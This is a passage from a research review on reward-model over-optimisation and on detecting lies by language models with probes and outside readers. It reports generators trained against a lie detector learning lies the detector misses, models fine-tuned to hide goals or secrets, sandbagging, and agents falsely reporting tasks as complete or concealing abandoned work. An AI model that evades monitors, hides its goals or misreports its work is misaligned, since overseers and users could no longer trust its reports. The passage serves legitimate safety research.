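When developers train a generator on a reward model's scores, the generator shifts towards whatever scores well, which could not happen in the cases discussed so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the danger as a change in distribution. The reward model learned from one set of answers, but training produces styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in that set, so its scores for them may be wrong. Over-optimisation happens when the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get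 worse.

Correcting one known bias in a reward model may lead generators to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone pushes generators towards sycophancy and confident wording, which reward models also favour. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), combining several reward models helps but leaves some exploitable blind spots.

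A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well a generator trained with it will perform. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. When they used 17 reward models to train a generator, those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Reward models built from a different starting model than the generator did much worse, even with high scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that more accurate verifiers did not consistently produce better generators on medical, financial and legal tasks.

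A frozen model's token probabilities can also serve as a training reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter generator for text to which a second model, the reader, assigned high probability. With the largest reader, the trained generator won 70% of comparisons with its original version. But this reward mainly teaches the generator to imitate the reader, including the reader's mistakes.

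### Training against a lie detector

Training can improve a model's general quality even if the scores are noisy. Deception is harder to address, because a lie that the detector misses may receive a higher reward than the truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when training with a lie detector produces honest models and when it produces models that lie undetected.

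One dataset contains 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one conversation, the instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the supplied context, so a reader can detect the deception without knowing what the generator believes.

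Cundy and Gleave's detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of a Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B in most experiments. They trained the probe on 5% of the data and used it to label the rest. They valued a truthful answer at 1, a detected lie at −1, and a missed lie at 2. These values represent a hurried labeller who prefers the lie unless the detector flags it and prompts a closer check. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this labeller prefers a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which does not match its own formula.

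They then trained generators on these labels with either DPO or GRPO. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the generator write several new answers to each prompt and reinforces those that a reward model scores highly. They used the detector only for labelling, so the reward model had to learn from the labels which lies the detector missed.

With GRPO, how often the trained generator lied depended sharply on the detector's recall. The generator lied in 8% of its answers when the detector had caught 95% of lies during labelling, and in 93% when it had caught 57%. The sharp change came at a recall of roughly 70% to 75%. If a generator lied at random and the detector caught a share t of its lies, the average reward per lie would be 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. Lying would then earn more than telling the truth only if t were below one third. The generators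 lied at much higher recall, so they must have learned to write the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

At realistic levels of recall, less than 25% of the answers from DPO generators were lies. Their training never sampled new answers, so it had little chance of finding lies that the detector would miss.

The third condition was how far training let the generator drift. GRPO maximizes the reward minus a penalty:

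J = R − β · KL

KL measures how much the generator's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the probe's recall was about 70% and β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. When recall was about 90%, β mattered much less. At the lowest β, the generator began every answer with the same odd phrase about "responding with caution", which suggests that it had learned wording that misled the probe.

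At 90% recall, the detector wrongly flagged only about 1% of truthful answers. But its training data closely matched the data it labelled, and it would probably do worse on unfamiliar lies. The generators' honesty may also have depended on the reward model being weak. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact reward values, the generators generally lied more at the same recall, presumably because this reward model was better at identifying the lies the detector missed. More capable reward models might learn to identify them from ordinary labels. The experiments used one dataset, simulated labellers and generators of at most 8 billion parameters that had already learned to be fairly honest.

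Many of the lies from the generator trained with the detector at 57% recall scored below the detector's threshold but still well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking trained generators with monitors that were not used for the labelling.

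## Can a reader detect deception by a model whose beliefs it cannot see?

Cundy and Gleave's detector had an advantage because every lie in their data contradicted something in the prompt. Other lies leave no such evidence. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied copies of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked two copies about a goal that only one of them had, and both denied it. If both copies give the same words, a reader can only guess which one is lying. A probe on the copies' own hidden states ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5% of the time.

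Hollinsworth and colleagues call a statement a contextual falsehood if the transcript contains clear evidence against it, such as a tool result. A statement is an introspective falsehood if the model believes the opposite but the transcript doesn't show this. Labelling an introspective falsehood requires knowing something about the model. Well-known facts are an intermediate case. Nearly every competent model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, so any model that answers "Lyon" is probably lying.

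### Probes on the liar's own activations

Deception is hard to detect even for self-probes, which have full access to the generator. The best-known ones come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the method. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", that stops before it becomes true or false. The two versions differ only in the instruction, so the probe has to learn how an instruction to deceive changes the hidden states.

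This worked well on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test, with AUROCs above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. But when Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

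Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B's own responses. With the original pair of instructions, the average AUROC was only 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.374 on lies told under pressure to 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie. In one of the pressure examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have classified honesty as deceptive because the role called for a lie.

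The researchers trained more probes with other pairs of instructions, many of them aimed at a specific type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates performance because the researchers chose each probe on the same data they scored it on. When they chose on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, the best probe on the first half was also the best on the second 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So different probes do seem to work better for different kinds of deception, although choosing the best one is unreliable. Probes trained directly on nine of the ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples, which suggests that the difficulty is in getting a probe trained on one kind of lie to work on another.

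Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies by open models, shows the same difficulty. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report that detectors often fail on this benchmark when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using 1,000 conversations from Cundy and Gleave's dataset. They then tested it on four of the benchmark's settings. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained within each setting, on hidden states from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

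| Setting | What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | What it is, for example by claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

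An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe ranked an honest response as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. A simpler possibility is that a false "I don't know how to do that" resembles a cautious refusal, and the probe had learned to associate caution with honesty. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in the harm-pressure data.

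An outside reader could easily recognize that a language model's claim to be human is false. It could also catch a wrong answer about biosecurity if it had learned the right one. But it has no direct way to find out whether another model knows a user's gender or how to carry out a dangerous task.

Lies that a model has learned through training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They kept only the denials that the model's written reasoning showed it knew were false. Probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these lies, compared with 0.91 on lies that a prompt had requested. At the chosen threshold, their balanced accuracy was 0.52, where chance is 0.50.

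The best detector in that comparison was an outside model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when prompted to judge the transcripts with the reasoning included. The selection of transcripts favoured it, because every lie had to be visible in the reasoning, but this also shows how an overseer can help a reader by providing the reasoning. If a model writes "I do know the user is female" in its reasoning and then denies it in its answer, the reader can detect the lie from the contradiction in the text.

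Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from self-probes by training them on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of a conversation, fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and take the difference between the probe's scores. Their main probe is a small transformer that combines information from many tokens and layers. They tested whether it could distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it did not have, using eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

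However, a method that uses no activations did about as well. Scoring responses by the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" after the same follow-up question gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. This requires the generator's token probabilities but not its weights. When a closed model's token probabilities are available, questioning the model may reveal more about a hidden goal than any separate reader could.

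Self-probes also miss some cases for reasons unrelated to their quality. The eighth model promoted a fictional cloud provider only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in a sense, the model did not believe it had the goal when talking to free-tier users.

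### Agents that misreport their work

AgentDecept is the most direct test of whether a separate reader's activations can detect deception. Zhang and colleagues gave nine recent models 477 tasks in simulated apps, each with a pressure that might lead an agent to mislead the user. An authority figure might forbid part of the task, a file might be corrupted, or a service might limit the number of queries. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota before deleting any emails, then told the user that all the eligible threads were gone. Gemini misled the user in 25% of the runs the researchers could classify, the highest rate of the nine, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

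An automated auditor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the labels. It extracted quotations from the agent's reports and the tool records, and a separate call decided whether they conflicted. The researchers repeated this three times for each run, and at least two verdicts had to agree. For concealment and equivocation, the auditor also had to show that the agent had seen the relevant fact before it wrote the misleading report.

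The reader, GLM-4.7-Flash, processed the complete runs, and the linear probes used its hidden states at layer 27. Each probe scored every token of the agent's text, and the highest score became the score for the run. These are the results on runs by Gemini models:

| Target | Deceptive runs | Other runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
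| Any of the three kinds | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The percentages in the column headings are false positive rates per turn, while recall is per run. At the 2% threshold, the falsification probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive runs. Every honest run above the threshold outranks all 16, so the AUROC could not be as high as 0.979 if more than about 5% of honest runs were above it. If false alarms were independent, about 28% would be, because a run averaged 16 turns. The false alarms must therefore cluster in a few runs, unless the turns used to set the threshold came from different runs.

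The second row provides very little evidence about concealment and equivocation, because it adds only two deceptive runs to those in the first row, and 37 of its 39 involve falsification. Yet at the 2% rate the combined detector caught only 14 runs, compared with 21 for the falsification probe alone. The combined detector flags a run when any of its three probes crosses its threshold, so the other two probes seem to have added mostly false alarms, which forced the thresholds up.

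A score based on single tokens is also poorly suited to detecting concealment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to add some songs to a playlist and remove others, but it abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. Every word about the additions may have been true, so a reader would have to compare the whole report with the original request to notice the omission.

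Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write additional training dialogues, both deceptive and honest, from 12 templates. The same model also audited the runs and was one of the two Gemini models that took part in the benchmark, so a probe could have benefited from recognizing its habits of wording. In describing the probes, the researchers also do not explain how they separated training runs from test runs. The 477 tasks are variants of only 257 originals, and different models attempted the same tasks, so related runs could have appeared in both sets, which would make the AUROC too high.

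Even if the result holds up, it concerns a contextual falsehood. GLM's input included both the tool record of the exhausted quota and the claim that the emails were gone. The task is close to checking an answer against a source document, so a reader could succeed without any information about the agent's intent. Detecting such falsehoods is still valuable because users of such agents often see only the final report.

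### A shared signature of lying?

Some researchers hope that lying produces similar activations in all language models. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on one model family and used them to detect lies in another. Hidden states from different models are not directly comparable, so Nyoma described each one by its similarity to a fixed set of reference points. He ran the same 48 neutral prompts through every model and recorded the hidden states a₁ to a₄₈. Any other hidden state h from that model then becomes a list of 48 numbers:

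c_i = (h · a_i) / (|h| |a_i|)

Each number is the cosine of the angle between h and one reference state. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The list has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another's. Nyoma used small models from three families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B), which gave both honest and false answers about 24 facts. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98 across the six pairings, with a mean of 0.933.

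Nyoma got lies by asking the model to play a fiction game and honest answers by simply asking the question. As he acknowledges, a probe could separate the two by detecting the game. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same risk in studies of models that behave differently when monitored, where a probe that detects which prompt the model received will flag every answer to that prompt, whatever the answer is.

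Nyoma therefore added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game, and tested probes across both families and formats. The mean AUROC fell to 0.821, which is good evidence that the probes had learned more than one template. But in both games, the prompt includes a request to say something false, so the probes may still have detected the request. The honest prompts were also shorter. When Nyoma padded them to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacted strongly to the padding, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

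When Nyoma tried to steer Qwen by adding the direction to its hidden states during honest answers, the model wrote what he calls fiction-mode text, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury, rather than plausible lies. He concludes that the direction can reveal deception but not cause it. The result would also make sense if the direction mostly represented fiction.

*Rift* also proposes a measure that needs no labels, called residual rank. It takes the hidden states for all L tokens of a text, arranges them as the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how much the rows vary along successive directions. The measure is the share left over after the eight largest:

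RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / Σ σ_i

Nyoma fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to answer honestly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and another to give the same wrong answers without a trigger. The first model's residual rank was 0.165 when it gave wrong answers, while the second model's was 0.077. He attributes the difference to a conflict between the first model's knowledge and its output. But the first model's honest answers scored 0.076, almost the same as the second model's wrong ones, and the prompts for both lacked the trigger. The trigger's extra text alone could have raised the score, since residual rank is sensitive to length and is always zero for a text of eight tokens or fewer.

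Even a perfect result of this kind would not help much with closed models. Nyoma transferred the probe between models, but still had to run Phi-3 and collect its hidden states to detect its lies, so the method requires the weights of the model being tested. For Qwen itself to detect Phi-3's lie, it would have to process Phi-3's finished answer. From the answer alone, Qwen might detect that the statement was false, but not whether Phi-3 represented it as false. If Qwen also received the fiction-game instruction, the text would already reveal the deception.

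### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment is to compare a self-probe on an open model's lies with a probe on a second model that reads the same transcripts, but there seems to be no published study of this kind. Zhang and colleagues could not have run a self-probe on Gemini's AgentDecept runs because Gemini's weights are closed. For the same reason, Cundy and Gleave could not have run one on the lies by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that their Llama probe detected. Studies with open models usually probe each model on its own responses, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does with four models.

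Several studies compare self-probes with an outside model's stated verdict. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On Qwen3.5-397B's actions, their best self-probe had an AUROC of 0.987, while the best monitor that saw only the text, without the agent's reasoning, had 0.977. The gap was much wider at a 1% false positive rate, where one of their self-probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, another large open model, did by reading the transcript. An outside model can therefore rank such actions almost as well as a self-probe, but it may still miss many of them when false alarms have to be rare.

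In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen and DeepSeek models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Self-probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on larger ones and over 90% on a larger reasoning model. The researchers consider the probes competitive with GPT-4o's judgment of the same arguments. However, GPT-4o could judge the arguments without detecting deception, by working out which exam answer was right.

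Indirect evidence also suggests that reading a lie and telling one have something in common. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on transcripts almost all written by other models, so the probes learned from models processing text they had not written. The probes then worked on lies that the probed models themselves told. We might expect them to work on new text by other models too, at least when the transcript contains evidence of deception.

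This similarity could be misleading for introspective falsehoods. Suppose an ordinary Qwen model reads a conversation in which the assistant, the role Qwen itself usually plays, denies having a hidden goal. Qwen has no such goal, so its hidden states might represent the denial as honest. The probe would then measure the reader's beliefs about itself, when the overseer wanted to know about the generator.

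### Which deceptions leave evidence

False reports about actions are the most promising target, provided the overseer gives the reader the record of those actions as well as the final message, because the record contains the evidence needed to detect the lie. Both AgentDecept and Cundy and Gleave's experiments involve lies of this general type.

A reader who knows the facts can detect false claims about the world without seeing the generator's beliefs. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected answers from Qwen3 models about subjects politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had probably learned the facts. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored on these subjects, could classify the answers by checking whether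 they were true. The Qwen models did almost as well when prompted to treat their own answers as another model's and judge them. Linear self-probes came close for the smaller of the two Qwen models but did worse for the larger.

This approach can work even where self-probes have nothing to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a system that returns stored answers. Its internals would contain no pattern common to the false answers, but anyone who knew the right answers could still identify them. However, a fact-checker doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. That may be good enough for a user who needs a correct answer, but not for an investigator who wants to know whether a model is trying to deceive people, since deception calls for a different response from ordinary error.

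Some harmful statements are not lies. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a belief probe flagged in every test a model that hid its hostile views, but never flagged one that had learned to regard its hostility as right. A reader that judges how harmful the text is might catch both models, because it does not depend on a conflict between what a model believes and what it says.

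A reader usually can't detect a model's hidden goals or secret knowledge from a single denial, but they may show up in its other outputs. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to know that its user was female and to keep this secret. When asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. But when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". On new tasks where gender was relevant, the more consistent of the two base models used the secret 78% of the time.

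A reader that saw only the denial would have no reason to doubt it. If the reader also saw a few dozen translations for users who had never mentioned their gender, the constant feminine forms would contradict the denial, much as a tool record contradicts a false report. Nobody seems to have tested a reader's activations on collections like this. The method would also fail if nothing the model wrote reflected the hidden belief.

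## Do the internals add anything to what the text already shows?

AgentDecept's probes may have learned to recognize one model's wording, and the same could be true of any probe on a reader. Since a reader has only the text to work from, a sceptic could describe the probe as a text classifier with a compute-heavy first step. It is still unclear whether a reader's training lets it extract something that a classifier that uses less compute would miss, or whether both just pick up length, style and quirks of the benchmark.

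The usual simple baseline is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. A linear classifier trained on these counts uses no information beyond its labelled examples, but it often performs almost as well as a probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), its AUROC for detecting sycophancy was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the probes' on a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 lower on a Llama model. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used probes to tell whether a file was locked while a Qwen model worked as an agent. The probes averaged 79% balanced accuracy and TF-IDF 77%, a difference within the margin of error.

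How much the internals add depends largely on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, where a few telltale words reveal the label. On sentiment, probes beat word counts by 0.13. Probes should also be better at detecting factual errors, since word counts can't show that "1932" contradicts a source that gives 1931. But word counts can show that an answer is long or vague, which may be enough to score well on a flawed benchmark.

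### Length and flawed labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well answer length alone identifies wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so ranking answers by length gave average AUROCs of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. EigenScore, which measures how much a model's hidden states vary over repeated answers, scored 0.75 and 0.69. Its correlation with length was over 0.8 for both models, and on Mistral it did no better than length, so there it may have measured little besides length.

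Labels can also inflate the score of a detector that tracks answer length. Many earlier studies counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, which penalizes long answers even when they are right. On one dataset, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral's answers under such labels and 0.58 under labels from GPT-4o mini.

Length explains much less on RAGTruth, which has human labels. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best Grounding Probe's score slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

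### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some benchmarks contain a stronger cue, because the prompt includes the correct answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of answers. In four of them, the usual set-up shows the model both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so matching texts can be enough to succeed. The paper describes the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of this cue, because a model answers freely and its answers are labelled afterwards.

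To measure the cue, the researchers computed the TF-IDF similarity between hallucinated and reference answers, without any model. The table compares this text score with two linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The first probe, SAPLMA, is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's method that uses one layer's hidden state at the last token. The second, DRIFT, is the researchers' own method and uses the differences between four layers' averaged hidden states.

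| Collection | Correct answer in prompt? | Text score | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | no | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

DRIFT's score on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the researchers replaced the supplied answers with freely generated ones. This drop is their best evidence that the cue inflates scores, although freely written errors may also be harder to spot than errors made for a benchmark. Not every method used the cue. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, and several well-known methods that need no labels were near chance on most of the collections. These low scores mean that either the methods or the researchers' versions of them don't work.

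SAPLMA and DRIFT survived, each averaging 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models. But HaluBench is less clean than Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest. They give its text score as about 0.50 in a diagram and 0.77 in their results, and the higher figure leaves the probes a lead of only 0.14. Other numbers conflict too. For example, DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The general warning is therefore more reliable than any single score.

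Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that no method beat chance on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached 0.88 to 0.89. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and DRIFT turns each response into 49,164 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 training responses and restricted the probe to 512 dimensions.

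The labels may also have been wrong for the test. RAGTruth's annotators marked responses by six older models, none of which is among the twelve in PARALLAX. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses, the labels did not apply to them. If it processed the old responses, it was reading other models' text, and the result mainly shows that 400 examples are too few.

### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

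Someone who already has a good text-based detector needs to know how much hidden states would improve it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this as

Δ_H = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

S* is a detector that doesn't use hidden states, and S* + H is the same detector with a probe's score added. S* combines five classifiers, which use the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and uncertainty signals, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples.

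Li and colleagues tested two generators on cybersecurity questions, using a multiple-choice task and an open-ended one. In the open-ended task, the generator had to give the catalogue number of a described weakness or technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a number that doesn't exist.

| Task and generator | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Baseline plus hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
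| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A better way of extracting Qwen's hidden states raised its open-ended gain to 0.004. The hidden states alone gave an AUROC of 0.94, lower than the 0.98 from the catalogue number alone. The same invented catalogue numbers could occur in both training and test data, so a classifier could memorize them.

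The open-ended gains are tiny mostly because the baseline was already close to a perfect score. All four gains in the table are between 14% and 17% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so hidden states seem about equally useful in both tasks. The gain also depends on how well the baseline uses the text. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain was 0.060 when the text classifier was given only the chosen option, and 0.039 when it was also given Llama's full response.

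These are the generator's own hidden states, so part of the gain may come from privileged knowledge that a reader lacks. But a reader may have learned facts that the generator never did, and the word-count classifiers in the baseline have no such knowledge. A reader's gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the one Li and colleagues report. If the generator is closed, its token probabilities may also be unavailable, which would weaken the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the uncertainty signals, hidden states added more, but the combined detector did worse overall.

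*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) is a closer test for readers. It used a separate 14-billion-parameter model to measure how sensitive each sentence is to changes in the source. On RAGTruth, adding these measurements improved four weaker verifiers but not the two strongest. The measurements are not raw hidden states, but the result suggests that a reader adds less when the text-based detector is already good.

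### Controls that would settle the matter

The most informative control for a detector would be a text classifier as large as the reader, fine-tuned on the same labels. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run one. LettuceDetect, the main detector they compare against, is far smaller than any of their readers. They do cite two fine-tuned language models with F1 scores of 81.8% and 83.9% on RAGTruth, well above the best probe's 76.3%. If fine-tuning the reader gave similar results, the probe's advantage would be its lower compute use rather than its accuracy.

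Another control is to give the same reader a good prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single untuned prompt, but a fair test would tune the prompt for each reader and include some labelled examples.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, which use random labels to test for memorization. On RAGTruth, one could give each source document a random label and train a probe on some of the responses to each document. If the probe then predicted the labels of other responses to the same documents, it would be recognizing the documents, and its success on the real labels might also come from recognizing them.

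Many studies only shuffle the training labels, which is a weaker check. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions got 63.6% right and fell to 10.6%, about chance, with shuffled labels. This rules out some leaks between training and test data. But TF-IDF got 54.6% on the same texts, so only the remaining nine points suggest anything beyond word choice. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only a probe's lead over the strongest text baseline. Even that lead is overstated if researchers use the test data to choose the probe's best layer.

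It is easy to control for length by comparing answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a detector that uses hidden states with an external judge in four length groups. The detector did better in all four, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 against the judge's 0.89 to 0.97.

Finally, the test should include questions and a generator that the probe has not seen. Rathmayr and colleagues tested both, so their result is among the better-controlled ones for a reader, even though they did not include the larger text classifier or the tuned prompt.

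### Changed and hostile conditions

A probe that relies on a shortcut will fail when the shortcut stops working. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions normally and while playing roles that contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. On Llama-3.3-70B, most earlier truth and lie probes separated the true answers from the false ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But only the false answers came after role instructions, so a probe could separate the two by detecting the role.

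The researchers then placed both answers after the same role instructions. The score of Cooney and colleagues' probe, which uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The score of Cundy and Gleave's probe barely changed (0.91 to 0.90), probably because their training pairs also shared instructions.

Cundy and Gleave's probe had a different weakness, in that its scores seem to conflate honesty with obedience. In another test, the instructions asked for answers in square brackets, and the model answered a sum either correctly in round brackets or incorrectly in square ones. The probe scored the correct answer as more truthful only 3% of the time.

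Better training data fixed much of this. von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe partly on examples where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, and it scored 0.98 whether or not the answers shared role instructions. This is encouraging because the model had not written the true answers under those instructions, so it was partly in a reader's position. But some shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' shortcut tests but scored only 0.17 when the answers shared role instructions.

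Agents under attack are a harder case. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained self-probes on ordinary runs to predict wrong tool calls, then tested them under three hostile conditions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.70 in ordinary runs to 0.43 in one hostile condition, where the entropy of the model's token probabilities scored 0.76. The probe did not get worse in the other two conditions. Only six of 72 comparisons were statistically significant, all from this model and condition. The training sets were also small, with about a thousand steps in total for three models.

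A probe can rank runs well and still fail at a fixed alarm threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) predicted whether a Qwen agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its data. One self-probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. With other probes, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new tasks. Adding activations to a strong text-based detector did not help in this setting.

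Activations helped Gao recognize high-stakes messages, which the model was processing but had not written. At the 5% setting, recall rose from 38% to 64%. However, the baseline used only word patterns, so a stronger text classifier might have done as well as the activations.

### A cheap second opinion

A reader can be useful even if its internals add no information beyond the text, because probing them takes little compute. After the reader's forward pass, computing the probe's score takes less than half a millisecond. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe screened every conversation and passed uncertain ones to a larger model. This matched the performance of the strongest prompted model with a fraction of the compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar results from earlier work. A separate reader saves less than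 a probe on the generator, because it needs its own forward pass, while the generator's is made anyway.

Probes can also work with few labels on some tasks. Four hundred labels were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench, but not enough for RAGTruth. Word-count classifiers need labels too. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, their AUROC on toxicity rose from 0.84 with 500 labels to 0.90 with about 5,000.

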